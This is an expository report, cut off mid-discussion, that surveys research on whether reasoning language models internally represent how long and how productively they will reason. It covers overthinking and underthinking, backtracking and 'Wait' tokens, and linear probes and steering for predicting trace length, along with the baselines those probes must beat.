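# Do Reasoning Models Internally Represent the Pace and Course of Their Own Reasoning?

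## What it would mean for a model to represent the pace of its reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a trace, or chain of thought. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to many thousands, and its length isn't fixed in advance, though an operator can cap it. In DeepSeek-R1, a widely studied open model, one special token opens the trace and another, the end-of-thinking token, closes it before the answer begins.

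Longer reasoning traces use more compute, and the extra length does not always help. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together. This is a textbook exercise, and the answer is 720. The model kept writing "Wait", reopened points it had already dealt with, and had reached no conclusion after 2,048 tokens. This is overthinking, which means reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. Underthinking is the opposite fault, in which a model drops a promising line of reasoning before working it through.

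Someone reading a trace sees these faults only as they happen. The numbers a model computes while it writes might show more, such as how much text is still to come or whether a reversal is near. Finding such information would not by itself settle whether the model represents the pace of its reasoning, because people use "represent" for both weak and strong claims.

### How a trace comes about

A language model writes one token at a time in a loop. At each step, it reads the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then draws one token and appends it to the text. The loop has no set budget or stopping time. The reasoning trace ends when the routine draws the end-of-thinking token, which is in the vocabulary like any other token.

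On each pass, the model processes the text through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, usually of several thousand numbers. These vectors are its activations, or hidden states. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at each token use the vectors at earlier tokens but not later ones. The activations at token 500 therefore depend only on the prompt and the first 500 tokens, so any information they carry about token 2,000 is a forecast.

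Chance limits how accurate the forecast can be. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, sampled ten answers to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model whose answers average about 230 tokens on these problems. The length of one answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The activations at the end of the prompt were the same for all ten answers to a problem, so they could not be used to predict which answers would be longer.

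### The quantities at issue

In a finished trace of T tokens, the token at position t has remaining length r = T − t and progress p = t/T. Token 500 of a 2,000-token trace, for example, has r = 1,500 and p = 0.25. If the sampling routine later happened to draw "Wait" and the model rechecked its work, adding 800 tokens, the same token would have r = 2,300 and p ≈ 0.18.

| Quantity at token 500 | Without the recheck | With the recheck |
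|---|---|---|
| Total length | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Remaining length | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Progress | 0.25 | about 0.18 |

The first 500 tokens are the same in both columns, and so are the activations at token 500. Only the labels differ, because researchers compute them afterwards from the finished trace. At best, an estimate at token 500 can give some average over the ways the trace might continue. A good estimate must also allow remaining length to rise and progress to fall. If the recheck begins at token 1,800, remaining length jumps from 200 to 1,000 and progress falls from 0.90 to 0.64.

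Remaining length and progress are different targets. Two traces can both have a progress of 0.25 when one has 150 tokens left and the other has 15,000, so a predictor may do well on progress and still be far off on remaining length.

Whether the model has settled on an answer is another separate quantity. A model may reach its final answer at token 600 of 2,000 and spend the other 1,400 checking it, so the answer is settled when progress is only 0.3. A model can also settle early on a wrong answer. The last quantity is the model's next move, which may be to backtrack (turn back to revise or recheck), stall, switch to another approach or stop. This quantity is categorical, and a model could contain signs that it is about to backtrack without containing any estimate of length.

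### Reading activations and changing them

The standard instrument for reading a quantity is the linear probe, a small predictor fitted to activations while the model itself stays frozen. Its prediction for an activation vector h is

ŷ = w·h + b

where the weights w and the constant b are the numbers that give the smallest error on a set of example traces. For progress, Eisenstadt and colleagues paired the last-layer activation at each token with that token's relative position and fitted the weights by least squares. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) the researchers cut the trace into ten equal stretches instead and had the probe choose one. For a yes-or-no quantity the same sum passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

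Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful predictor might compute the quantity from other information in the activations, and its success would then reflect that computation rather than the model's representation. They also have to test probes on questions that weren't used to fit them. Activations within one trace closely resemble each other, so the probing study *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) holds out whole questions so that no trace is split between fitting and testing.

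The weights w pick out a direction, a line in activation space along which the predicted quantity rises. A cruder way to find a direction is the difference in means,

v = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation over one group of examples, say tokens just before the model backtracks, and μ₀ the average over another, say ordinary tokens. Crude can be an advantage when data are scarce. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of diverging response modes in language models, researchers found a direction twice, on two separate halves of their examples. The two difference-in-means directions nearly agreed, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean identical). Directions from a regression method reached only 0.29.

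Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If v is a probe's own weight vector w, the probe's reading changes by α‖w‖² through arithmetic alone, so the evidence has to come from changes in the text. The opposite operation, ablation, removes the activation's component along a direction. If v̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, the ablated activation is h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂, which leaves no component along v̂ for later layers to use.

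### Four claims of rising strength

In machine learning, any internal state of a network can be called a "representation", and in that sense the answer to this report's question is trivially yes. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes a stricter definition, under which a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last condition on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The distinction between carrying information and using it is less controversial, and most of the evidence on pace falls somewhere between the two.

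1. **Decodable.** A probe can recover the quantity from the model's activations.
2. **Decodable beyond baselines.** The probe does better than simple predictors that need no such information.
3. **Steerable.** Changing the activations along the direction changes how long the model reasons or what it does next.
4. **Consulted.** The unaltered model's own computation depends on the estimate in ordinary use.

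Showing that a quantity is decodable requires low error on held-out questions, but this is a weak result on its own. If traces in a collection average 2,000 tokens, dividing a token's position by 2,000 puts token 500 a quarter of the way through without using any activations. Any probe that can decode token position can produce the same estimate.

A probe therefore has to outperform alternatives of this kind. For remaining length, Merzouk and colleagues used a constant guess (the median) and a countdown that starts from an estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token. They also fitted probes of the same design to shuffled labels. On the school mathematics problems, these probes were wrong by about 67 tokens on average, barely better than the constant guess at 70, while the probe with true labels was wrong by 34.5. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language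 Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that a probe can score well by memorising word identities, and that researchers introduced tasks with random labels to detect this. Shuffled labels guard against the same problem, but they do not rule out a clock, so the countdown is also needed.

Testing steerability requires an experiment on the running model. The length of the trace, or the rate of backtracking, should shift one way as α increases and the other way as it decreases, while the text stays coherent. A random direction of the same size should not have this effect. Even a clean result would not show whether the model relies on that direction when it isn't being steered.

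The claim that the model uses the estimate is the hardest to support, because it is about the model's normal operation but can only be tested by intervening. Researchers usually remove the natural activity, or replace it with activity the model would produce in another situation, and check whether behaviour changes in the specific way expected if the model uses the estimate. In the running example, they could overwrite the progress signal at token 500 with its typical value at token 1,900. If the model uses the signal, it should start to wrap up its reasoning.

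Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a test of this kind on a smaller, related problem. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. To do this well, the model has to count the characters on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the characters left with the length of the next word. The researchers found activity corresponding to each of these quantities. Deleting the part of activation space that holds the character count seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. On a line of 42 characters, substituting the average activation for other counts changed whether the model broke the line, so the model uses an estimate of the remaining room in this task.

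In the same study, a linear probe recovered the character count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), but the count lay along a curve spanning six dimensions. An experimenter who deleted only the probe's direction might have left much of the count in place and wrongly concluded that the model didn't use it.

Models often hold information that they don't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of where models hold information about upcoming text, found that most of the open models tested had such information at the newline token, but that what they wrote next depended on the last word before the newline. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers could read a concept's parent category from Qwen3 14B with reasonable accuracy, but the directions they found had only weak control over the words the model predicted. Examining a probe's weights more closely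 doesn't settle whether the model uses the information either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations behind a truthfulness probe into separate features and showed that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

Papers do not always distinguish between what can be decoded from a model and what the model tracks. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on the first few tokens of a trace predict whether the eventual answer will be right, even when the problems are balanced for difficulty. It concludes that models "internally track their own progress". But the probes only support the claim that correctness can be decoded, and showing that models track their progress would require an intervention. Merzouk and colleagues are more careful.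 They show that their direction can lengthen and shorten answers, but they avoid the word "plan" because they have not shown that the model uses that direction when left undisturbed.

### Why next-token training might be enough

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Nobody deliberately teaches it how much text it has left to write, so it is not obvious why it would represent anything about a point 1,500 tokens ahead.

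One reason a model might track its position in a text is that it has to predict the end, giving the ending token a low probability in the middle and a high one at the close. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained small recurrent networks on strings of nested brackets, some with an end-of-sequence token to predict and some without. The hidden states spread out according to position in the string in the networks that had to predict the end, and did so much less in the others. But on strings ten times longer than any in training, the networks that tracked length were much worse than the others at closing brackets correctly.

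This explains signals near the end of a trace better than signals in the middle. At token 500, the right probability for the end-of-thinking token is close to zero whether 300 or 3,000 tokens remain, so distinguishing the two cases would do little to help a model predict the next token.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways in which a model's activations could come to carry information about later text. The first is "breadcrumbs", where features that help predict the next token also happen to be informative about later ones. For example, the difficulty of a problem, or the stage the algebra has reached, affects the next word and also correlates with how much work is left. The second is "pre-caching". Later tokens can read an earlier token's activations through attention, so training also adjusts the weights that produce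 those activations to reduce errors at the later tokens. This can build features at the earlier token that help only with later predictions.

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models with that second route blocked. The myopic models failed on an artificial task that required preparation. On ordinary text, a small myopic GPT-2 model did only slightly worse than a normally trained one, with a prediction error of 3.40 versus 3.28, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters.

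*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies circuit sharing as another way features can arise. A model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it needs at one position is also computed at the others. A detector for "nearly finished" that is useful at token 1,990 would also run at token 500, where a probe could pick up its faint signal.

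One of Rofin and colleagues' experiments studied something close to progress through a trace. They trained tiny models on 64-token excerpts from children's stories and asked which part of the training signal produced each feature. Grammatical features came mostly from predicting the next token, but a feature for the excerpt's position in the original story began to form through pre-caching. The myopic versions of these models did far worse overall (3.29 against 2.53, where lower is better), a bigger gap than Wu and colleagues found in a larger model. This fits poorly with the idea that pre-caching grows with scale, although the data and training differed. In Gemma 2, a full-sized language model, Rofin and colleagues found that pre-cached features contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is a very short distance compared with the length of a trace. They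 take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

More generally, a model can predict text better if it keeps track of the hidden situation that produces the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained networks on sequences from known random processes and found that the activations encoded the probabilities of the process's possible hidden states. Those probabilities carry information about the whole future of the sequence, beyond the next token. For a worked solution, the hidden situation plausibly includes how far the solver has got. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which typically rewards a complete trace for reaching the right answer. This could strengthen a model's representation of its progress, but the experiments only covered next-token training.

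None of these routes involves planning as people do it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable but plans nothing. They count a representation of a future word or idea as planning only if it causes the model to produce that word or idea and also shapes the text before it to fit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar test, in which suppressing the feature for a future token must change the tokens leading up to it. Planning the length of a trace in this sense would require something like a target, such as "finish near token 2,000", that made the model skip or add a check to meet it. A forecast based on difficulty and stage has no such target. Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over very short spans. For example, Qwen-3 models have features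 for "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a" just before it. But even the large Qwen-3 models seldom planned across a single line of rhyming verse.

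## What the text of reasoning traces shows about pace

A reader can learn a good deal about a trace's pace without looking at activations, by counting tokens and noticing repeated checks in the text. Anyone who can run the model can also cut a trace off partway and ask for an answer. These simpler methods should be among the baselines that a probe has to outperform.

### The first measurements

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024), Chen, Xu and colleagues published the first measurement of overthinking. They counted how many times a model solved the same problem within one response. QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, two early open reasoning models, mostly produced two to four solutions. They produced more on easier problems, and the later solutions added little accuracy.

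A month later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, named underthinking and measured it. They had another language model mark every point where a trace changed approach. Wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones on average and changed approach far more often. Because a model that never found a workable approach would also change approach often, the researchers tested for underthinking by checking whether any abandoned approach would have worked. Two other reasoning models read each stretch of reasoning, together with the correct answer, and judged whether it could lead to that answer.

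For a wrong response of T tokens whose first workable approach ends at token T̂, the underthinking score is

1 − T̂/T

and it is zero if no approach was workable. One QwQ response had a workable approach by token 411, dropped it and ran on to token 7,681, for a score of 0.95. DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 0.37 and 0.65, depending on the problems.

Wang and colleagues also reported that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one workable approach. That figure is probably too high, because their judges accepted 18% of the 55 stretches of reasoning in a test where every stretch had ended in a wrong answer. At that rate, if the judges' errors were independent, they would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one approach in a trace with ten unworkable ones. The underthinking score has the same weakness.

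Researchers are still working on underthinking. *SteadyThought* (October 2026) trains models to stay with promising approaches and attributes underthinking to their failure to recognise which approaches are promising. The text of a trace can't confirm that explanation, because it concerns what happens inside the model.

### How much of a trace comes after the answer

In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) tested when a model first reaches its final answer. They split reasoning traces into steps at paragraph breaks and, after each step, added a prompt that made the model answer immediately. They called the earliest step whose trial answer matched the final answer the "golden step". Across five open models and five sets of mathematics and science problems, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the golden step.

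The steps after the golden step, about half of a typical trace, are not necessarily wasted. A trial answer can match the final one at step 10, change at step 15 and return at step 30, and the golden step is still step 10. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess matches the final answer one time in four. The golden step can also be identified only after the trace ends, because finding it requires the final answer.

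Rules that could work during generation did much worse. When Min and colleagues stopped the model as soon as its confidence in a trial answer passed 95%, the answer was wrong 44% of the time. When they stopped it after three identical trial answers in a row, the answer was wrong 64% of the time. In 42% and 55% of these failures, respectively, the full trace went on to reach the right answer, which shows that a model can repeat a wrong answer for several steps and then correct it.

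The newest figure is higher. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampled sixteen answers at each stopping point and measured how many were correct. Across six open models, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 points below that peak. Some of this is due to chance, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, which makes the other scores look worse by comparison. With only four answers per stopping point, the share of tokens after the peak was 74.7%, so it would probably fall below 64.3% with more than sixteen.

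The share of tokens that come after the peak is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, 79% of tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 61% and accuracy fell by 17 points. The share also differed by an average of 20 points between two traces by the same model on the same question. With perfect hindsight, choosing a separate stopping point for each trace matched the accuracy of full reasoning with about 14% of the tokens, while setting one cap per question required 35%. Information that becomes available during a trace could therefore save more tokens than information available before it starts.

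*First Try Matters* (2025) measures the text that follows the first candidate answer a model writes without being forced to answer. This text took up 17–48% of tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5%. Most of it confirmed the answer already given.

A system can save some of these tokens without reading activations. Min and colleagues trained a small text model to detect when a step repeats the one before it, and asked for trial answers only at those points. Their system stops the trace if the trial answers agree and the reasoning model's confidence in them is high. It also cuts off persistent repetition late in a trace. It used 26% fewer tokens on average with no loss of accuracy, which gives a baseline for any probe meant to save compute.

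### Early repairs and late bursts

Backtracking is an ambiguous sign, because a model that never reconsiders will miss its own mistakes. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) tried to distinguish useful from useless backtracking by when it happens. They sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About 69% of the 6,000 traces ended in the right answer.

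The researchers treated each line of a trace as a segment. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, labelled every segment as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting, and gave a confidence for each label. Its confidence in "backtrack", from 0 to 100, served as a severity score. A segment counts as a backtrack if its score reaches a chosen threshold, and backtracks that begin within 500 words of each other form a burst. In one trace, the model works out that an equation has no solution, then brings up a theorem that implies it must have one. Four lines in a row, including "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps", score 60 or 70 and form one burst. The researchers had no human labels to check the scores against.

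Nearly every trace backtracked at some point, whether it ended right or wrong. On the 2024 problems, at a moderate threshold, the first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that an early, isolated repair is compatible with success, which seems right. Relative to their length, though, correct traces first backtracked later than wrong ones. The median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong one had 14,898, so the first backtrack came about a third of the way through a typical correct trace and a fifth of the way through a typical wrong one.

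Correct and wrong traces differed most clearly at the end. In the last twentieth, backtracks made up 4–5% of segments in correct traces and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more bursts of two or more backtracks, about 4.7 per trace compared with 1.8 in correct ones. Eleven other combinations of model and problem set showed the same tendency, although it was weak on GPQA, where traces are shorter. These averages pool easy and hard problems, so difficulty could explain part of the gap by causing both the errors and the late backtracks.

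While a model is still writing, nobody can tell which twentieth of the trace will be the last. The researchers therefore built a rule for early exit (stopping a trace from outside) that uses only the text so far. At a fixed checkpoint, a classifier uses the rate, clustering and timing of backtracks to estimate whether the trace will end in a wrong answer, and the rule drops the trace if a wrong answer seems likely. They fitted the classifier on other problems and replayed it over finished traces. The table gives the accuracy of the traces each rule kept on the 2024 problems, compared with 73.2% without any rule.

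| Checkpoint | Drop every longer trace | Burst rule | Backtracking rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 10.0% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| 5,000 words | 45.7% | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| 8,000 words | 71.9% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 words | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

At 2,000 words, the burst rule scores far higher than the length limit only because the length limit discards 99.8% of all traces. The length limit's score of 10.0% is exactly three problems out of thirty, which suggests that a problem with no surviving trace counts as a failure. Compared with using no rule, the burst rule gains 0.3 points at 2,000 words, loses 5 at 5,000 and gains 0.7 at 8,000, while dropping between 22% and 65% of traces. The burst rule clearly helps only at 12,000 words, where the length limit does slightly better than it does. The rate of backtracking alone works about as well as the full rule. In statistical tests,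 bursts carried some information beyond the rate, but evidently too little to improve the decision.

### "Wait" before and after the jump

The most familiar mark of backtracking is the word "Wait". In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model gives this word at the start of each new paragraph. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the average was 15% in traces that ended in the right answer and 26% in traces that ended in a wrong one. The word's role depends on where it appears.

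The researchers cut traces at successive points, asked the model for an answer at each, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct one. This probability often stayed low for a long time and then jumped. They placed the jump where the average over the next four steps most exceeds the average over the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", because it typically revises or extends the argument, as in "Wait, but in this case". They call a "wait" after the jump a "recall", because it typically goes back over a solution the model has already reached, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

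Rethinks work better in some models than in others. The DeepSeek model was trained on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B, built on the same base model, was trained on about 1,000. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but the DeepSeek model's were about four times as likely to precede a very large rise in the probability of the correct answer. A model can apparently learn to use the word from relatively few examples without learning when to use it.

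Both labels depend only on whether the "wait" comes before or after the jump. A "wait" before the jump counts as a rethink even if it changes nothing, and one after the jump counts as a recall even if it starts a thorough re-examination. Finding the jump requires the correct answer and the finished trace, so someone watching a live trace can't tell which kind of "wait" has just appeared. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational.

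### Who gives up and who persists

Reasoning traces may be long simply because the problems are hard. People also take longer over hard problems, and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and models on the same items to see whether they spend the extra time in the same way. The main task was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid. Reasoning models wrote longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, with modest rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

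Wang calls this sensitivity to difficulty "difficulty registration" and contrasts it with "deliberation allocation", which is how a solver distributes further work once a problem has turned out to be hard. Two solvers can agree on which puzzles are hard even though one quickly drops hopeless attempts and the other continues them.

On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than successful ones. The quickest quarter of human failures involved a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter 79, so some people stopped early while others worked hard and still got it wrong. Failed model traces also contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

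The evidence on models is weaker than the evidence on people. Each model tried each puzzle once, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle and can't show how one model's successful and failed attempts differ. Successes were also rare, and QwQ-32B failed 380 of its 400 puzzles. The estimates went in the same direction on a test of intuitive reasoning. But on a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, and a difference between the groups appeared only in a joint analysis. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test.

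Wang interprets the gap with a standard account of when further thought is worth its cost. Another step is worthwhile if

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] > κ

where V(sₜ) is the value of stopping now with the best answer available, E is the expected value given the current state, and κ is the cost of the step. A model could register difficulty well and still run on for too long, either because it overrates what the next step will achieve or because its training rewarded features of long responses for their own sake. Trace length doesn't distinguish these explanations. Wang proposes giving repeated runs of the same problem different token budgets at random, to see whether the extra tokens buy accuracy. The truncated traces of Guan and colleagues offer a partial answer, since most steps late in a trace left accuracy unchanged.

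### Doubt or habit

Suppose a model reaches its answer at token 600 but writes "Wait, let me double-check" at token 1,800. Something in its computation may have indicated a real chance of error, or the recheck may be a habit learned from training traces that usually contain a check near the end.

The results of such checks suggest that models make them out of habit. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after a first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the formatting. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), spontaneous changes of course were rare and did not reliably help, even when the model was uncertain. However, when the researchers added a cue to reconsider and ran the model again, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%.

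Some evidence also suggests that these words improve accuracy. When Hwang and colleagues stopped the DeepSeek model from using words associated with wrong answers, including "wait" and "alternatively", its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. But this removed both rethinks and recalls, so the loss may have nothing to do with late checks.

A check can be sensible even if it changes nothing. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer and checks it carefully will usually find that it was right. Rechecks that come from doubt and rechecks that come from habit can therefore have the same wording and mostly the same outcomes. If rechecks come from doubt, they should be more frequent when the model's computation contains signs of an error, even among traces that read equally well up to that point. Testing this requires measuring the model's activations just before it writes "Wait".

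## Probes read before reasoning begins: is the length planned?

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found a signal about the length of a trace at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They concluded that reasoning models plan in advance how long they will reason. Other researchers have since confirmed that activations at the end of the prompt help to predict length, though some find the signal weak. However, length can be predictable even if the model has not planned it.

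### Forecasting length from the question

Sheng and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They recorded the activations at the token that opens the trace. This token is the same for every problem, so any differences between its activations come from the problem text before it. At each layer they fitted a linear probe to predict the number of tokens in the trace, choosing the weights w and constant b that minimise

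Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the length of the trace for problem i and hᵢ is the activation vector. This method is called Lasso regression. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to fit accidents of the training problems.

On the held-out tenth of the problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Deeper layers gave better predictions. Most of these models belong to the Qwen family, but correlations were similar, at about 0.84, in a Llama-based model.

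A correlation of 0.84 means that the predictions account for about 70% of the variance in length. It doesn't measure how many tokens the probe is off by, since predictions that were all half the true length would still correlate perfectly. The correlation was also calculated across all five difficulty levels together. Harder problems have longer traces, so a probe that could only tell a problem's level would still correlate with length. Sheng and colleagues did not compare their probe with a predictor that used the problem's level or wording, so their result shows that length can be decoded before reasoning starts, but not that the probe does better than such a predictor.

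### One direction for difficulty

Sheng and colleagues then asked what form the signal takes. They computed four difference-in-means vectors,

rᵢ = μᵢ − μ₁ for i = 2, 3, 4, 5

where μᵢ is the average activation over problems of level i. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 in the layer where they agreed best. They also grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that each level required. The researchers conclude that a model sets up a single direction before it starts reasoning and encodes the intended amount of reasoning in the size of the vector.

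Some of this agreement comes from subtracting the same μ₁ in all four vectors. If the five averages were unrelated random points, the cosine similarities would be about 0.5 rather than zero. A value of 0.99 is far higher, so the averages lie close to a line. But the researchers built the vectors from difficulty labels, not lengths, so the line could represent difficulty or anything else that changes steadily from level 1 to level 5, such as how advanced the topic is.

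As further evidence, they applied the length probe to the vectors themselves and mostly got positive predictions. This adds little. Leaving aside the constant, the probe's output for such a vector is

w·(μᵢ − μ₁) = w·μᵢ − w·μ₁

which is the average predicted length at level i minus the average predicted length at level 1. Any linear probe that predicts longer traces for harder problems will give a positive number here. Adding the vector to a running model's activations does lengthen its traces, which is stronger evidence, though it concerns steering rather than what the model does when undisturbed.

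Sheng and colleagues also suggest that the probe could detect overthinking before it happens. They altered 100 general questions using other researchers' attack, which was designed to make reasoning models produce longer traces while still answering correctly. The probe predicted much longer traces for the altered versions than for the originals. But the two versions have different text, so a predictor that uses only the words might also separate them. A long prediction also doesn't necessarily indicate overthinking, because the probe predicts long traces for hard problems too.

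To detect overthinking, a probe would need to estimate both how much reasoning a problem requires and how much the model will do. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to doing this. Small networks read the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and predicted how likely the model was to answer correctly at different reasoning budgets. The best correlation was 0.742, from a layer just past the middle of the model.

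### What the wording gives away, and what chance hides

Merzouk and colleagues supplied the missing baselines. They tested three ordinary chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of natural-language questions. At the end of the prompt, their probe's average error was 12% to 43% lower than that of always guessing the median length for the set.

For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, they also measured how well surface features of the question predict response length. These features were the question's length and its words, with rarer words weighted more heavily.

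| Predictor of answer length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 |
| Length of the question | 52.4 |
| Words in the question | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Probe on the activations | 42.3 |
| Floor set by chance | 30.0 to 34.8 |

The probe improves on the constant guess by 16.4 tokens. Surface features alone recover 8.2 of those, so about half of the improvement requires no access to the model. The floor comes from the experiment that sampled ten answers to every problem. It is a range because the typical spread depends on whether the median includes the answer being scored. The probe's error is only 8 to 12 tokens above this floor, which is close for a single linear layer.

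Chance affects more than the average error. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from two chat models and found that the longest answer could be two to four times the median. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports the same pattern from 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A prompt therefore has a distribution of lengths with a long upper tail, and a predictor has to choose one number to stand for it. Let R(a) be the average absolute error from always guessing a, and L the length of an answer. Then

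R(a + 1) − R(a) = 2P(L ≤ a) − 1

The best guess is the median, because the error falls as the guess rises until half of the answers are no longer than the guess. A probe that performed perfectly by this measure would still miss the occasional answers that run to four times the usual length, which an operator would most like to know about.

Wang and colleagues scored predictors against the median length of the sixteen answers, which removes most of the random variation from the score. A predictor that used all the relevant information in the prompt would therefore have an error close to zero. Their best method, a small network reading the last layer at the end of the prompt, had an average error of 56.8 tokens in a Qwen model and 44.3 in a Llama model, compared with 131.8 and 94.7 for a constant guess. More than 40% of the constant guess's error remained, and random variation in sampling can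 explain little of it. A separate model that estimates length from the prompt had errors of 89.2 and 64.5, so it achieved more than half of the network's improvement over the constant guess. On programming problems, however, the separate model did slightly worse than the constant guess, while the network reading activations did much better.

*Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) seems to go too far in concluding that hidden states already encode "sufficient signals for length determination". In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the paper's method had an average error of 113.2 tokens on the Qwen model, not far below that of the constant guess.

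These baselines are the most careful measurements, but they come from chat models whose answers usually run to a few hundred tokens. Merzouk and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens and excluded any that didn't finish, which removed 31% of Llama's test answers on their set of long reasoning problems. *OUTLETS* (2026), a study of length prediction for systems that serve models to users, describes length as harder to predict for reasoning models because their outputs are longer and more variable.

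### Twelve tasks with little early signal

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against early planning. The researchers ran probes on twelve tasks, from commonsense questions to competition mathematics, using Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on those tasks. They expected the second model to reason more decisively and so to show as much planning as one could hope for. In both models, the activations at the start of the trace predicted its total length poorly on most tasks.

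Two tasks, Parity and Subsum, were exceptions. In Parity, the model decides whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Subsum, it finds the largest sum it can make from a list without using neighbouring numbers. The probe predicted length well on both, but in both the model works through the input item by item, so a longer input means a longer trace and the probe needs only the input length to make its prediction.

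A third task, Cycle, removes this shortcut. The prompt lists up to 100 links between labelled points. The links form either one loop or two, and the model must say whether a path connects two given points. It follows the links one at a time, so the length of its trace depends on how far apart the two points are. The number of links limits this distance but doesn't determine it. Predictions on this task were unreliable. A model would have to trace the path to know its length, and tracing the path is what the reasoning is for.

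Merzouk and colleagues saw the same shortcut when they asked Llama-3.1-8B to count down from a stated number. Their probe was off by 5.3 tokens on average, compared with 150.2 for a constant guess. It did better than on any set of real questions because the prompt contained the number.

How can these results stand beside correlations above 0.8? The two studies differ in almost every respect.

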